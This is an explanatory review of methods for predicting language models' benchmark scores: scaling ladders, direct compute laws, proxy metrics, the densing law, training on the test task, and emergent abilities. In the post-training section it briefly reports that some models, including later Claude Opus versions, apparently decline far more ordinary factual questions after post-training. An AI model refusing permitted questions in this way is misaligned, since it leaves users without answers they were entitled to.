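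The method predicts accuracy in two steps, with a task-specific loss in between. For each question, the researchers took the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the text of the correct answer, and divided it by the answer's length in bytes. The average over all questions is the task loss. They assumed that it follows the same law as ordinary loss, L(N, D) = A/N^α + B/D^β + E. A sigmoid then turns the task loss into accuracy:

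accuracy = a / (1 + e^(−k(L − L₀))) + b

Here b is close to 100%, the accuracy expected when the loss is near zero. The constant a is negative, and its absolute value is the drop from b to the guessing level. L₀ is the loss at the midpoint of the curve, and k sets how steep the curve is. Each task has its own constants. The researchers fitted the loss law to the 16 finished models and the sigmoid to about 1,400 checkpoints saved during their training.

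They also tried replacing the task loss with the loss on C4, a collection of ordinary web text. The table shows the absolute errors in points for both versions. ARC-Easy and ARC-Challenge are the easier and harder parts of ARC.

| Task | Task loss, 7B | Task loss, 13B | Web text loss, 7B | Web text loss, 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.6 | 0.3 | 1.1 | 2.6 |
| PIQA (everyday physical tasks) | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
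| HellaSwag | 1.2 | 2.1 | 3.7 | 4.7 |
| Social IQa (social situations) | 1.2 | 1.7 | 3.7 | 4.7 |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 3.1 | 3.5 | 4.2 | 5.2 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 5.2 | 3.7 | 1.0 | 5.1 |
| ARC-Easy | 8.0 | 10.0 | 1.0 | 1.7 |
| ARC-Challenge | 10.4 | 11.1 | 0.9 | 2.5 |
| Average | 3.8 | 4.2 | 2.0 | 3.5 |

Predictions from the task loss were within about 2 points on four tasks but badly wrong on both parts of ARC. Predictions from web text loss had a lower average error, entirely because of ARC and OpenBookQA. Bhagia and colleagues still recommend the task loss as the default. It did better on MMLU and HellaSwag, which give the most reliable comparison because they have more than 10,000 questions each, while OpenBookQA has only 500.

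The MMLU result depends on the test format. The testing software calculated a ladder model's loss on each of the four options separately, without listing them together in the prompt, and counted the option with the lowest loss as the model's answer. In the usual exam format, the prompt lists the options and the model picks a letter, but models this small can only guess. To predict MMLU scores in that format, the researchers had to fit the sigmoid to checkpoints of the target models, taken up to halfway through training for the 7B model and a quarter of the way for the 13B. The errors were then 0.3 and 0.4 points, but by that stage the developer has already spent much of the training money.

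### How an error in the loss reaches the score

ARC-Easy shows how the errors add up. With its fitted constants, the two formulas are

L = 79,412/N^0.66 + 3,958/D^0.42 + 0.56

accuracy = 1 − 0.65 / (1 + e^(−4.13(L − 0.74)))

For the 7B target, the size and data terms are 0.026 and 0.020, which gives a predicted loss of 0.606 and a predicted accuracy of 76.3%. The predicted loss was 13.3% too high, so the true loss was about 0.535, for which the sigmoid gives an accuracy of 80.5%. The model actually scored about 84%, so roughly 4 points of the accuracy error came from the loss prediction and another 4 from the sigmoid.

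The predicted loss was too high because the formula's fitted floor, E, is 0.56, which is above the loss the 7B model reached. The formula could not have predicted the true value for any model size or amount of data.

On CommonsenseQA, the predicted loss was off by nearly as much, 11.7%, but the final error was only 3.1 points because the sigmoid was accurate to within 1% when given the true loss. On OpenBookQA, the predicted loss was within 1.3% of the true loss, and most of the error came from the sigmoid.

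Bhagia and colleagues also tried predicting accuracy from a measure that takes account of the wrong options as well, but its values lie so close together that tiny errors matter. On PIQA, a value of 0.69 corresponds to guessing and 0.65 to 83% accuracy. For the 13B model, a 0.6% error in this measure became a 2.9% error in predicted accuracy. On MMLU, the final predictions were off by 9 and 10 points.

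A developer can get some warning of such failures before training the target model. The researchers measured how much the task loss of their largest ladder model fluctuated over its last ten checkpoints. Across ten tasks, the correlation between this fluctuation and the sigmoid's error on the 7B model was 0.82. HellaSwag and PIQA had the steadiest losses and were among the easiest tasks to predict.

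### How small the models can be

The largest run in the ladder used about 2 × 10²¹ operations, while the 7B target used about 80 times as many and the 13B target about 200 times as many. Bhagia and colleagues later applied the same ladder to a 32B model trained on 6 trillion tokens, for which the ladder's compute was 0.45% of the target's. Errors were larger overall but stayed within 3 points on HellaSwag, PIQA and Social IQa. Shrinking the ladder reduced accuracy more, with the relative error on MMLU rising from 1.3% to about 12% when they cut the ladder's compute to 0.1% of the 7B model's. For a fixed budget, they advise adding larger models before training the small ones for longer.

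Poor training settings may explain part of the trouble with very small models. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, researchers at Meta and New York University fitted loss laws to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested them on one with 268 million. When they tried 4 or 16 combinations of settings, such as the learning rate, at each size, they found no usable law. With 64 combinations the law was visible but imprecise, and with 256 it was accurate. Small models are harder to tune, with about 8% of random settings coming close to the best loss at 4 million parameters, compared with 28% at 134 million. A badly tuned small model has a higher loss than its size warrants, which distorts the fitted curve. The researchers warn that extrapolation compounds small errors even with good tuning.

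### Predicting an average over tasks

Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, predicted the average error rate over 17 tasks instead of the score on each one. They first predicted a model's loss on C4 from its compute and its ratio of tokens to parameters, then converted the loss into an error rate:

error = ε − k · e^(−γL)

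Researchers predicted the average error rate of a 6.9-billion-parameter model trained on 138 billion tokens, using runs that took a twentieth of the compute. Across three training datasets, the predictions were off by 0.05%, 0.14% and 2.94% of the true error rate. Predictions for single tasks were much worse. They were off by 26 to 82% on HellaSwag and 5 to 29% on ARC-Easy, depending on the dataset. If a model gets 30% of questions wrong, an 82% miss is about 25 percentage points.

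Averaging helps because errors on single tasks partly cancel out, as they did in Epoch AI's back-tests. But the 0.05% error was partly luck. When Gadre and colleagues left the largest model, with 1.4 billion parameters, out of the second fit, the error on the same target rose to 10.64%. They had also chosen the 17 tasks from a pool of 46 because a model with 154 million parameters scored at least 10 points above chance on each. This rule is fair because a developer can apply it before training anything large, but it excludes tests as hard as MMLU. An average of this kind is useful for choosing between training recipes but is little help in predicting the score on any particular benchmark.

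### Predicting accuracy directly from compute

Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, argue that the detour through loss does more harm than good, because errors in the loss grow when the second formula converts them into accuracy. Their group at Apple trained 130 models with up to 17 billion parameters. They rescaled each score so that guessing counts as 0 and a perfect score as 1, called the result Q, and fitted

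−log Q = A/C^α

This formula has only two constants per benchmark. If α were 0.3, ten times as much compute would halve −log Q. A rescaled score Q of 50% would rise to 71%, and another tenfold increase would raise it to 84%.

The researchers fitted the law to runs of up to 6 × 10²¹ operations and predicted runs with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The mean absolute error over 12 benchmarks was 2.0 points, ranging from 0.5 on SciQ, a set of school science questions, to 5.6 on GSM8K. Two versions of the two-step method, applied to the same runs, had average errors of 4.4 and 4.7 points, compared with 1.5 for the direct law. The direct law's averages in this comparison match its averages over just five multiple-choice benchmarks, so the comparison probably leaves out the tests where the model has to write an answer.

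Bhagia and colleagues had reached the opposite conclusion. They merged their two formulas into one that predicts accuracy directly from model size and training tokens, and report average errors of more than 30 points. The merged formula did worse than the two separate ones on only four of the eight tasks, so a few failed fits must account for much of the average error. On CommonsenseQA, for example, the fitted accuracy didn't change with model size.

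The two tests differ in ways that could explain the disagreement. Fitting the merged formula meant estimating seven constants from 16 finished models, without the checkpoints that give the two-step sigmoid so much support. Krajewski and colleagues estimated two constants from runs at dozens of compute levels, all with 20 tokens per parameter. They also extrapolated less than sevenfold, compared with about 80-fold and 200-fold for the ladder. A simple direct law looks like the better choice for a developer who has many runs close to the target. Neither study shows how accurate it would be when extrapolating as far as the ladder does.

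Varying the ratio of tokens to parameters makes the direct law a little more complicated. Krajewski and colleagues replaced compute with separate terms for size and tokens:

−log Q = A/N^α + B/D^β

The mean absolute error was 1.8 points on held-out runs, which had either more compute or more tokens per parameter than the runs used for the fit. The law still depends on the data mix. When the researchers trained a second set of models only on C4, the models' scores on mathematics and programming stayed near chance.

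Direct fitting also needs small models that can do the task. Krajewski and colleagues used only runs that scored at least 5 points above guessing. Without such runs, predictions can be far off, as van Adrichem and colleagues found with Delphi, an open series of models trained with 3 × 10¹⁸ to 10²³ operations. Delphi's GSM8K scores stay near zero until about 10²² operations, and the largest model scored 25.9%. An ordinary curve fitted to models with up to 10²⁰ operations underestimated that score by about 13 points, and including models with up to 10²² operations reduced the error by only a point.

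One way to predict a planned model's score is to give smaller models hints. One such forecast came within 3 points of the actual score using a thousandth of the compute. In that forecast, a stronger model that could see the worked solution influenced each token the small model wrote. This version of the method requires the two models to share a vocabulary.

### Forecasts by the laboratories

The best-known forecast by a laboratory is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). Shortly after GPT-4's training began, OpenAI predicted the model's final loss on internal code from models that had used at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. It also predicted results on HumanEval from models that had used at most a thousandth of the compute, and recorded those predictions before training ended. The forecast is therefore stronger evidence than most of the tests above, in which researchers usually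 held back results that already existed.

The formula for HumanEval has nearly the same form as the later direct law from Apple:

−(average of log pass rate) = α · C^(−k)

The pass rate is the share of a model's attempts at a problem that succeed. The logarithm of a very low pass rate is hard to estimate, so OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems. It divided the rest into six groups by how well smaller models had done on them. OpenAI says its prediction was very accurate for the third-easiest group and almost as accurate for four others. GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group. "GPT-4 Technical Report" gives no numerical errors for these forecasts. They predict the average logarithm of the pass rate on selected problems, which is a different measure from the 67% that GPT-4 scored on the full test.

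Meta published a two-step forecast with Llama 3 in 2024, but only for ARC-Challenge. According to Bhagia and colleagues, it required first finding the best model size for each compute budget, which adds to the computation needed for the small runs. The work from 2025 and 2026 described here mostly tests methods on research models. It reports errors in far more detail than OpenAI did, but for models much smaller than the leading commercial ones.

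### Measuring how well a small model follows a solution

On hard reasoning tests, a small model's score can be misleading. In *Predicting LLM Reasoning Performance with Small Proxy Model*, Koh, Suk and colleagues (2025) tracked scores on MATH500, a set of competition mathematics problems, during training. Larger models improved steadily, while a 1-billion-parameter model tended to get worse.

Koh and colleagues therefore measure how well the small model predicts a solution written by a much stronger model. Their metric, rBridge, takes the negative log probability of each token in the solution and weights it by the stronger model's confidence in that token. The weights are meant to emphasize reasoning over formatting. Written-out reasoning also resembles the text that small models are trained on, and a 1B model's loss on the reasoning was 75% lower than on the benchmarks' own answers.

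In the main test, the researchers compared a 1B model with 13B and 32B models at 15 matching points in training. They used a curve to predict the larger model's score from the 1B model's rBridge value. For the 13B model, the mean absolute error over six benchmarks was 1.4 points, compared with 3.7 when they predicted from the 1B model's score instead. For the 32B model, the error was 1.5 points. Most of the improvement came from using the written reasoning, since removing the weights increased the errors by only about 0.1 points.

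But these curves use scores from the large model's own checkpoints, so the developer must already have trained it. Koh and colleagues ran one test closer to a real forecast. They fitted the curve to 1B and 7B models trained on one dataset, then used a 1B model trained on a different dataset to predict the score of its 7B counterpart. On GSM8K they predicted 8.2% and the model scored 8.3%. On CommonsenseQA they predicted 54.3%, almost 10 points too high. The average error over five benchmarks was 2.5 points, half the error from assuming that the new dataset made no difference.

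Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, also have a model read an expert's solution, but they don't need the expert's confidence in each token, so the solution can come from a person or from a commercial model that provides only text. At each token, they record measures such as whether the expert's token is among the model's five most likely and how uncertain the model is. Combining ten such measures with eight ways of weighting the tokens gives 80 proxy metrics.

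Developers can use small models to choose training data. DataDecide tested this on 25 data recipes. Its best proxy metric correctly predicted which of two recipes would do better at 1B parameters for more than 85% of pairs, using small models that took about 1/100,000 of the compute of the 1B models. Ranking the recipes by the small models' benchmark scores took roughly 10,000 times as much compute as the proxy metric to be as accurate. The 85% is probably somewhat optimistic, because the researchers identified the best of their 80 metrics after seeing the results.

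Patel and colleagues also used the proxy metrics to predict how one model, OLMo-3-7B, would improve with further training. They fitted curves to checkpoints from the first 80,000 steps and predicted accuracy at 1.4 million steps, about 18 times as many. The proxy metrics' average error over ten benchmarks was 2.4 points, compared with 5.9 for a curve based on web text loss and 5.5 for one based on compute. They were the most accurate on only five of the ten. Their error was 0.1 points on MMLU but 6.9 on OpenBookQA, where the compute curve was almost exactly right.

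To predict a model's final accuracy from a curve that converts a proxy metric into accuracy, a developer also needs the metric's value at the end of training. In a separate test, Patel and colleagues extrapolated the metrics over a roughly fourfold increase in compute, with an average error of 3% of the metrics' range. Both tests follow a single model of fixed size. The researchers leave open whether the same curves would hold from small models to large ones, as a developer planning a bigger model would need.

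## Why do newer models break predictions made from size?

Newer models usually score higher than models of the same size released a year or two earlier, so a curve fitted to older models tends to underestimate them. A developer extrapolating from its own small models can keep the training recipe fixed, but someone predicting a new release from older models can't. The new model's parameter count may also be secret, or not comparable with the counts used to fit the curve.

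### Undisclosed sizes

Only 25 of the 84 models in the score collection that Zeng and Papailiopoulos assembled in May 2026 have disclosed parameter counts. Those counts range from 1 billion to 1.6 trillion, so they hardly narrow down the sizes of the other models.

Li's test of obscure facts can roughly estimate a closed model's undisclosed size from its score. The 90% interval extends a factor of 3.2 in either direction. For OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the central estimate is 4.7 trillion parameters, and the interval runs from 1.5 to 15.1 trillion. In the four-option example with a slope of 1, this uncertainty about size turns a prediction of 62.5% into a range from 53% to 72%, even if the curve has no error.

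The central estimate also depends heavily on the scoring rules. An earlier version of Li's paper estimated that GPT-5.5 had 9.7 trillion parameters. *Sanity-checking "Incompressible Knowledge Probes"* (Benjamin and Lawrence, 2026) reran the analysis and found two problems. First, Li deducted points for wrong answers, but the code replaced any negative score on a difficulty level with zero. This mostly helped small models, which guess more often, so scores seemed to rise more slowly with size and a high score implied an enormous model. Second, about 9% of the questions were ambiguous or had wrong reference answers.

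Correcting both problems reduced the estimate for GPT-5.5 to about 1.5 trillion parameters. Benjamin and Lawrence don't believe that figure either, and take the drop as a sign that the method is unreliable for the leading models. Li's current version, which gives 4.7 trillion, has no penalty for wrong answers and leaves out 89 ambiguous questions. Getting such an estimate requires running the model on more than a thousand questions, so a predictor that uses it is predicting one score from another.

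### Total and active parameters

For mixture-of-experts models, a published size can still leave the prediction wide open. Consider a model with 600 billion parameters in total and 37 billion active, roughly the dimensions of DeepSeek-V3. Suppose that a dense model with 37 billion parameters scores 62.5% on the four-option test, and that all the models have the same amount of training text. The prediction then depends on which size goes into the curve:

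| Size used in the curve | Predicted score |
|---|---|
| Active parameters, 37 billion | 62.5% |
| A sixth of the total, 100 billion | 70.5% |
| Total parameters, 600 billion | 82.8% |

The middle row uses the discount implied by Hardy and colleagues' leaderboard analysis. The first and last rows differ by 20 points, more than the 7B and 70B models do in the original example.

Whether total or active parameters better predict a mixture-of-experts model's score depends on the benchmark. Total parameters seem to work better for recall of obscure facts. Among the 41 mixture-of-experts models in Li's data, total parameters explained 67% of the variation in scores and active parameters 41%. Benjamin and Lawrence think this comparison exaggerates the difference, because most of the active counts lie between 10 and 40 billion, and a narrow range makes a high R² hard to achieve. Active parameters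 were only about 13% worse for estimating the size of a left-out model. Benjamin and Lawrence still agree with Li's conclusion because, in other comparisons, a model with 600 billion total and 37 billion active parameters recalled facts about as well as a dense model with 600 billion.

### Higher scores at the same size

Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, tried to measure how quickly a fixed number of parameters becomes more capable. They define a model's capability density as

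density = effective parameters ÷ actual parameters

A model's effective parameter count is the number of parameters a reference model would need to get the same score. If a 7-billion-parameter model scores as well as a 14-billion-parameter reference model, its density, or effective parameters divided by actual parameters, is 2.

To find the effective size, the researchers trained reference models with 5 million to 800 million parameters and fitted a scaling law to their loss on the benchmark answers. These models were too weak to get meaningful scores, so they used larger open models to fit a sigmoid from loss to score. They then converted any other model's score to a loss, and that loss to the size a reference model trained on 1 trillion tokens would need to reach it.

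They applied this to 29 open base models and five benchmarks: MMLU, BBH, the mathematics test MATH, and the programming tests HumanEval and MBPP. The highest density so far achieved followed

ln(density) = A · t + B

with A about 0.007 per day, which means that it doubled every 3.3 months. For example, MiniCPM-2.4B matched or beat Mistral 7B four months after Mistral's release, with about a third of the parameters. A later version of the study in *Nature Machine Intelligence* covers 51 models released up to April 2025 and gives a doubling time of 3.5 months, according to Tsinghua University's *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"*.

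At that rate, the best new model performs like one about 11 times larger from a year earlier. In the worked example, a 7B model would go from 62.5% to 80%, so a size curve fitted the year before would underestimate its score by 17.5 points. The trend describes only the densest models, so the error for an ordinary release should be smaller.

Benjamin and Lawrence are sceptical of the densing law, although they only sketch their reasons. They object that Xiao and colleagues calibrated it on tiny models of their own and didn't control for obvious confounders. They also ask whether developers are simply spending more compute on small models.

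The densing law counts gains from longer training as gains in density, because it compares every model with a reference trained on 1 trillion tokens. For example, Llama 3 8B comes within about 3 points of Llama 2 70B on MMLU, which looks like an almost ninefold gain in density. But Llama 3 8B was trained on more than seven times as much text, so a predictor that includes training tokens would account for most of this gain.

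The trend also depends on what the benchmark measures. Li tested for it in recall of rare facts, using 100 open-weight models released between September 2023 and June 2026 and adding release date to the regression of score on size. If density doubled every 3.5 months, as the densing law predicts, scores at a fixed size should have risen by about 1.3 points a month. They rose by 0.13 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.04 to 0.33. Benjamin and Lawrence repeated the test with separate constants for each developer and each family, and also found almost no trend. But they reject Li's claim to have falsified the densing law, because they think the law was never about recall of rare facts.

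### Distillation and post-training

Distillation trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one, and pruning removes parts of a network. Xiao and colleagues compared some models compressed in these ways with the originals and found that compression usually lowered density, or capability relative to size. A distilled model therefore may not score higher than its size predicts, even though developers use distillation to get more out of a given size.

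A distilled model can have a lower density than the original and still do better than its parameter count suggests, because density is relative to size. Suppose an 8-billion-parameter model has a density of 2, so it performs like a 16-billion-parameter reference model. If its 4-billion-parameter distilled version has a density of 1.5, that version performs like a 6-billion-parameter reference model. Comparing a distilled model's density with the original's therefore doesn't show whether distilled models beat others of the same size, which someone using a size curve would need to know.

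Post-training can raise or lower a score substantially. Nemotron-70B is a version of Llama 3.1 70B with extensive further training by Nvidia. On Li's test it scores like a model with about 490 billion parameters, 7 times its real size. But Meta's post-trained Llama 3.1 and 3.3 models of the same size also score like models 3.5 to 4.2 times larger. Nvidia's training therefore accounts for perhaps 4 or 5 of the roughly 13 points by which Nemotron-70B beats the score predicted from its size.

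The prediction for Llama 4 Scout is off by a similar amount in the other direction. The model has 109 billion parameters but scores like one with 18 billion, about 12 points below the curve. Li suspects that post-training made it decline too many questions. Li gives the same explanation for the drop in scores across Anthropic's Claude Opus models, from 73.5% for version 4.6 to 67.6% for 4.7 and 61.9% for 4.8, all without extended reasoning. The later versions refuse far more often, and a refusal scores no higher than a wrong answer. When Li added a mild penalty for wrong answers, the order largely reversed.

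### Reasoning effort

Many current models can write out long reasoning before they answer, and users can often turn this off or adjust its length. The same model can therefore get different scores on one benchmark depending on this setting, but a curve based on size predicts only one score.

Li ran 30 models with and without this extra reasoning. Scores rose for 18 of them. The average change across all 30 was a gain of 2.3 points, but individual changes ranged from a loss of 11.0 points for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to a gain of 17.3 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. On Li's scale, a tenfold increase in size corresponds to 15.9 points, so reasoning makes DeepSeek V4 Pro look about 12 times larger. Its score on the second most obscure of the seven levels of questions rose from 16.5% to 46.4%.

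These effects are large for a test of recall, where there is little to reason about. The gains were largest on moderately obscure questions and disappeared on the most obscure ones, so Li thinks reasoning helps a model retrieve facts it has stored but can't supply facts it never learned. Benchmarks in mathematics or programming, where a model can work towards the answer, could well show bigger differences.

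Scoring rules affect this comparison too. Under Li's original rules, extra reasoning made Claude Opus 4.6 look 2.2 times larger. Benjamin and Lawrence's corrections reduced that factor to 1.2, and reduced the factor for xAI's Grok-4.20 from 4.9 to 3.9.

Published score collections mix results from different reasoning-effort settings. Zeng and Papailiopoulos keep one setting per model, typically the one its developer emphasises, and their collection includes 51 reasoning models and 31 non-reasoning models. In a curve fitted to such data, differences in reasoning effort appear as noise, or as an effect of size if the larger models tend to run at higher effort.

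### Training on the test task

Newer models may also have been trained more on the kind of question in the test. A developer might add instruction-following examples to the main training text, rewrite documents as questions and answers, or choose the data mix that gives the best benchmark scores. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) call these practices "training on the test task". They consider them legitimate, or at least unavoidable, whereas most researchers regard training on the test questions themselves as cheating.

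To measure its effect, they collected 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters and divided them into those trained before and after November 2023, around the time when technical reports began to mention such practices. They then fitted

accuracy = α · max(0, log C − c) + θ · N + r

In this formula, C is training compute, c is the point at which scores start to rise, and r is the accuracy expected from guessing. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones (it doesn't stand for size), so θ is the newer models' average lead at the same compute. The lead was 7.3 points on MMLU and 19.1 on GSM8K.

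Next they fine-tuned every model on the same data for each benchmark. For MMLU, they used about 100,000 questions from other multiple-choice tests, and for GSM8K, about 600,000 mathematics problems. The older models improved greatly, including some that had scored no better than guessing, while the newer ones gained relatively little. The newer models' lead shrank to 0.5 points on both benchmarks, a difference that is not statistically significant. Compute also predicted scores better, with the R² of the fitted formula rising from 0.94 to 0.99 on MMLU and from 0.90 to 0.96 on GSM8K.

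The researchers then reproduced the gap using only older models. They fine-tuned copies of the larger ones, those with at least as much training compute as the smallest newer model, on the same material. At the same compute, the copies led the models without fine-tuning by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K, much as newer models had led older ones. When the researchers then fine-tuned both groups, these leads shrank to 0.6 points.

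Another experiment makes it unlikely that the newer models had simply memorised MMLU questions. On ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag, where the prompt usually doesn't list the answer options, newer models had almost no lead. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues listed the options and asked for a letter, as MMLU does, newer models led by 12.0 and 11.4 points on the same questions. When they removed the options from the MMLU prompts, the newer models' lead fell to less than a point. The newer models seem to be better at answering multiple-choice questions without knowing much more.

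The fine-tuning also removed some differences between families. Before it, the Qwen 1.5 models were clearly ahead of Llama 2 on both tests, and every Pythia model scored at guessing level. Afterwards, all three families followed nearly the same curve. A family intercept on these two benchmarks therefore measures, at least partly, preparation for the test.

After fine-tuning, the newer models still improved slightly on the older ones. The researchers drew a line through the best scores at each level of compute, once for the older models and once for all models, and measured the area between the two lines. Fine-tuning reduced this area to about a sixth of its original size on MMLU and a fifth on GSM8K.

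The case is stronger for MMLU than for GSM8K. Training on hundreds of thousands of worked mathematics problems probably teaches a model some mathematics as well as the format of the test, so equal scores afterwards don't prove that the models were equally good at mathematics before. The results also come from base models with at most 70 billion parameters, although the researchers report similar findings for 36 instruction-tuned and chat models and for five harder benchmarks. None of the results cover today's reasoning models.

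A prediction of a published score has to account for the newer models' lead, whatever its cause, because nobody will fine-tune all the models before the test. But the experiment raises a doubt about the densing law. The law relies on MMLU and similar benchmarks without any such adjustment, so some of the apparent growth in density may come from better preparation for those tests.

### Forecasting from the release date

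Most of these changes raise scores over time, so a model's release date contains some information about all of them. The date is also public for every model. Pimpale and colleagues used it instead of size to forecast frontier performance, the best score any model has reached by a given date.

They compared six ways to forecast a benchmark score. Two predicted the score directly from scaled compute or release date, using a sigmoid. The other four first predicted a general measure of ability, then used it to predict the score. This measure was either the model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and choose the better one, or a general capability factor, a weighted combination of benchmark scores that captures as much of the difference between models as possible.

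The methods that use an intermediate measure of ability forecast a benchmark score in two steps. First, a straight line fitted only to frontier models gives the expected ability at a future date. Then a sigmoid fitted to all the models converts that ability into a score. The forecast doesn't require any scores from the future model.

The table gives the RMSE in points when the researchers used older models to forecast the scores of frontier models in the next group. It covers the same 38 models and six benchmarks as their tests of compute curves.

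| Intermediate step | Starting from scaled compute | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Chatbot Arena rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| General capability factor | 10.5 | 8.2 |

The best method predicted the general factor from release date, then the benchmark score from the general factor. The intermediate step probably helps because general ability rose almost in a straight line over time, while scores on a single benchmark may be flat at first and rise steeply later. But few models are on the frontier at any time, and some of the test periods lasted only two months. The difference between 8.2 and 9.5 points is therefore weak evidence for one method over the other, and the test can't show how quickly errors grow over a year or more.

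Pimpale and colleagues based their actual forecasts on Chatbot Arena ratings, since nearly all leading models had one and many lacked the benchmark scores needed for the general factor. In early 2025, they forecast scores on three tests of AI agents, systems that use tools to carry out longer tasks. SWE-bench Verified consists of real software problems, Cybench of cybersecurity challenges, and RE-Bench of machine learning research tasks on which a score of 1 matches a human expert.

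An agent's score also depends on its scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and manages its work. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified with the researchers' simple scaffold and 62% with the best public one. They therefore made separate forecasts for simple and highly tuned agents:

| Benchmark and agent | Forecast for January 2026 | Expected date of a 90% score |
|---|---|---|
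| SWE-bench Verified, simple | 54% | January 2028 |
| SWE-bench Verified, tuned | 87% | March 2026 |
| Cybench, simple | 55% | June 2027 |
| Cybench, tuned | 66% | December 2026 |

For RE-Bench, they forecast a score of 0.73 in January 2026 and expert level around December 2026. The 95% intervals are wide. For a tuned agent to score 90%, the interval runs from October 2025 to September 2027 on SWE-bench Verified and from April 2026 to April 2029 on Cybench. For expert level on RE-Bench, it runs from August 2025 to May 2033.

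A fair check compares a forecast with scores from the same kind of agent. Developers usually announce scores from agents built to do well, which can test the forecasts for tuned agents but not those for simple ones. The simple scaffold allowed at most 50 messages and 2 million tokens per task and did not use extra reasoning. Pimpale and colleagues warned that progress could outpace all their forecasts, because nearly all the models in their data predated the shift to long reasoning.

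Release date cannot replace size in predicting a particular model's score. Llama 3 8B and 70B came out on the same day, so a forecast from date alone would give them the same score, although they are almost 13 points apart on MMLU. Dates can still help in choosing which models to fit. Zeng and Papailiopoulos predicted scores for the newest third of their models from either the oldest third or the middle third, plus three known scores for each new model. The predictions from the middle third were more accurate.

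## What happens when the task or the metric changes?

Size, family and release date describe the model, but a score also depends on the test and the scoring rule. Two scoring rules applied to the same answers can produce curves of very different shapes, and only one may be easy to extrapolate.

Suppose the correct answer is ten tokens long and the metric is exact match, so all ten tokens must be right. If a model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability p¹⁰. Per-token accuracies of 0.90, 0.95 and 0.99 then give exact-match scores of about 35%, 60% and 90%, so a 9-point gain in per-token accuracy raises the score by more than 55 points.

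Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, combined this effect with the power law for loss. If the loss on each token falls with model size N, an answer of m tokens gives

loss = (c/N)^α

per-token accuracy = e^(−loss)

exact match ≈ e^(−m · loss)

The table follows a ten-token answer when each tenfold increase in size halves the loss:

| Relative model size | Loss per token | Per-token accuracy | Exact match | Average wrong tokens |
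|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 50% | 0.1% | 5.0 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 70% | 3% | 3.0 |
| 100 | 0.175 | 84% | 17% | 1.6 |
| 1,000 | 0.088 | 92% | 42% | 0.8 |
| 10,000 | 0.044 | 96% | 65% | 0.4 |

On a test with 200 questions, the smallest model would probably score zero and the next about 3%. Someone who saw only those two scores would have little reason to expect 42% two model sizes later, even though the number of wrong tokens had been falling all along.

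The exact-match curve is still predictable in principle, since its negative logarithm is m(c/N)^α, the same form as the law that Krajewski and colleagues fitted directly to scores. In practice, using the logarithm is difficult because it requires an accurate estimate of a score very close to zero.

### The dispute over emergent tasks

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. The paper collects dozens of examples. On a set of short arithmetic problems, scores stayed close to zero until 13 billion parameters for GPT-3 models and 68 billion for Google's LaMDA models.

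Word in Context, a benchmark that asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, shows how a forecast can fail. GPT-3 and Chinchilla did no better than guessing at any size, with up to about 5 × 10²³ training operations. GPT-3's developers suggested that the architecture or the training objective might be at fault. But PaLM, which had neither of the changes they proposed, beat guessing once it was scaled to 540 billion parameters and 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations. A curve fitted to the earlier models' scores would not have predicted this improvement.

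Wei and colleagues say that better training data can lower the model size at which an ability appears. They list MMLU as an example of such an ability because models from three families needed far more than 10²² training operations to beat guessing. Phi-2 later scored far above guessing with only about 2 × 10²² operations.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argue that many of these jumps come from the metric. More than 92% of the emergent abilities that researchers had identified by hand in BIG-bench appear under just two of its 39 metrics, exact match and multiple-choice accuracy, which both give full credit or none.

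"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tests whether sudden jumps in score come from the choice of metric. Four sizes of GPT-3 multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit numbers. Exact-match scores on the longer answers jumped at the largest size, but the same outputs improved steadily with model size when scored by how many tokens had to be added, deleted or replaced to correct each answer. With more test questions, the small models' exact-match scores turned out to be low but not zero. For LaMDA, jumps in multiple-choice accuracy disappeared under the Brier score.

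Changing the metric can create an apparent jump in performance. Small image-recognition networks get steadily better at reading handwritten digits as they grow, but the improvement looks sudden if a network only gets credit for reading a whole set of digits correctly.

Wei and colleagues had already considered whether the choice of metric explains the jumps in score. On six emergent BIG-bench tasks, they found that the loss on the correct answer fell while the score was still flat. They nevertheless called the choice of metric "at best an incomplete explanation", because jumps also occur on classification tasks, where there is no long answer to get partly right. A falling loss also doesn't show at what size the score will start to rise.

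Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, provide stronger evidence for real thresholds. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same mix of English and Chinese text and tested checkpoints on 12 datasets. On eight, scores rose steadily as the training loss fell. On the other four, which were MMLU, its Chinese counterpart C-Eval, GSM8K and a Chinese counterpart of GSM8K, all three models stayed at guessing level until the loss fell to about 2.2. For MMLU and C-Eval, the threshold also appeared in two continuous metrics, the probability of the right option and the Brier score.

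The Brier score improved somewhat before the threshold, but this needn't mean the models had learned any answers. On a four-option question, a model that puts all its probability on a random option has an average Brier score of 1.5. If it divides its probability equally instead, its score improves to 0.75, even though its probabilities still don't favor the correct option.

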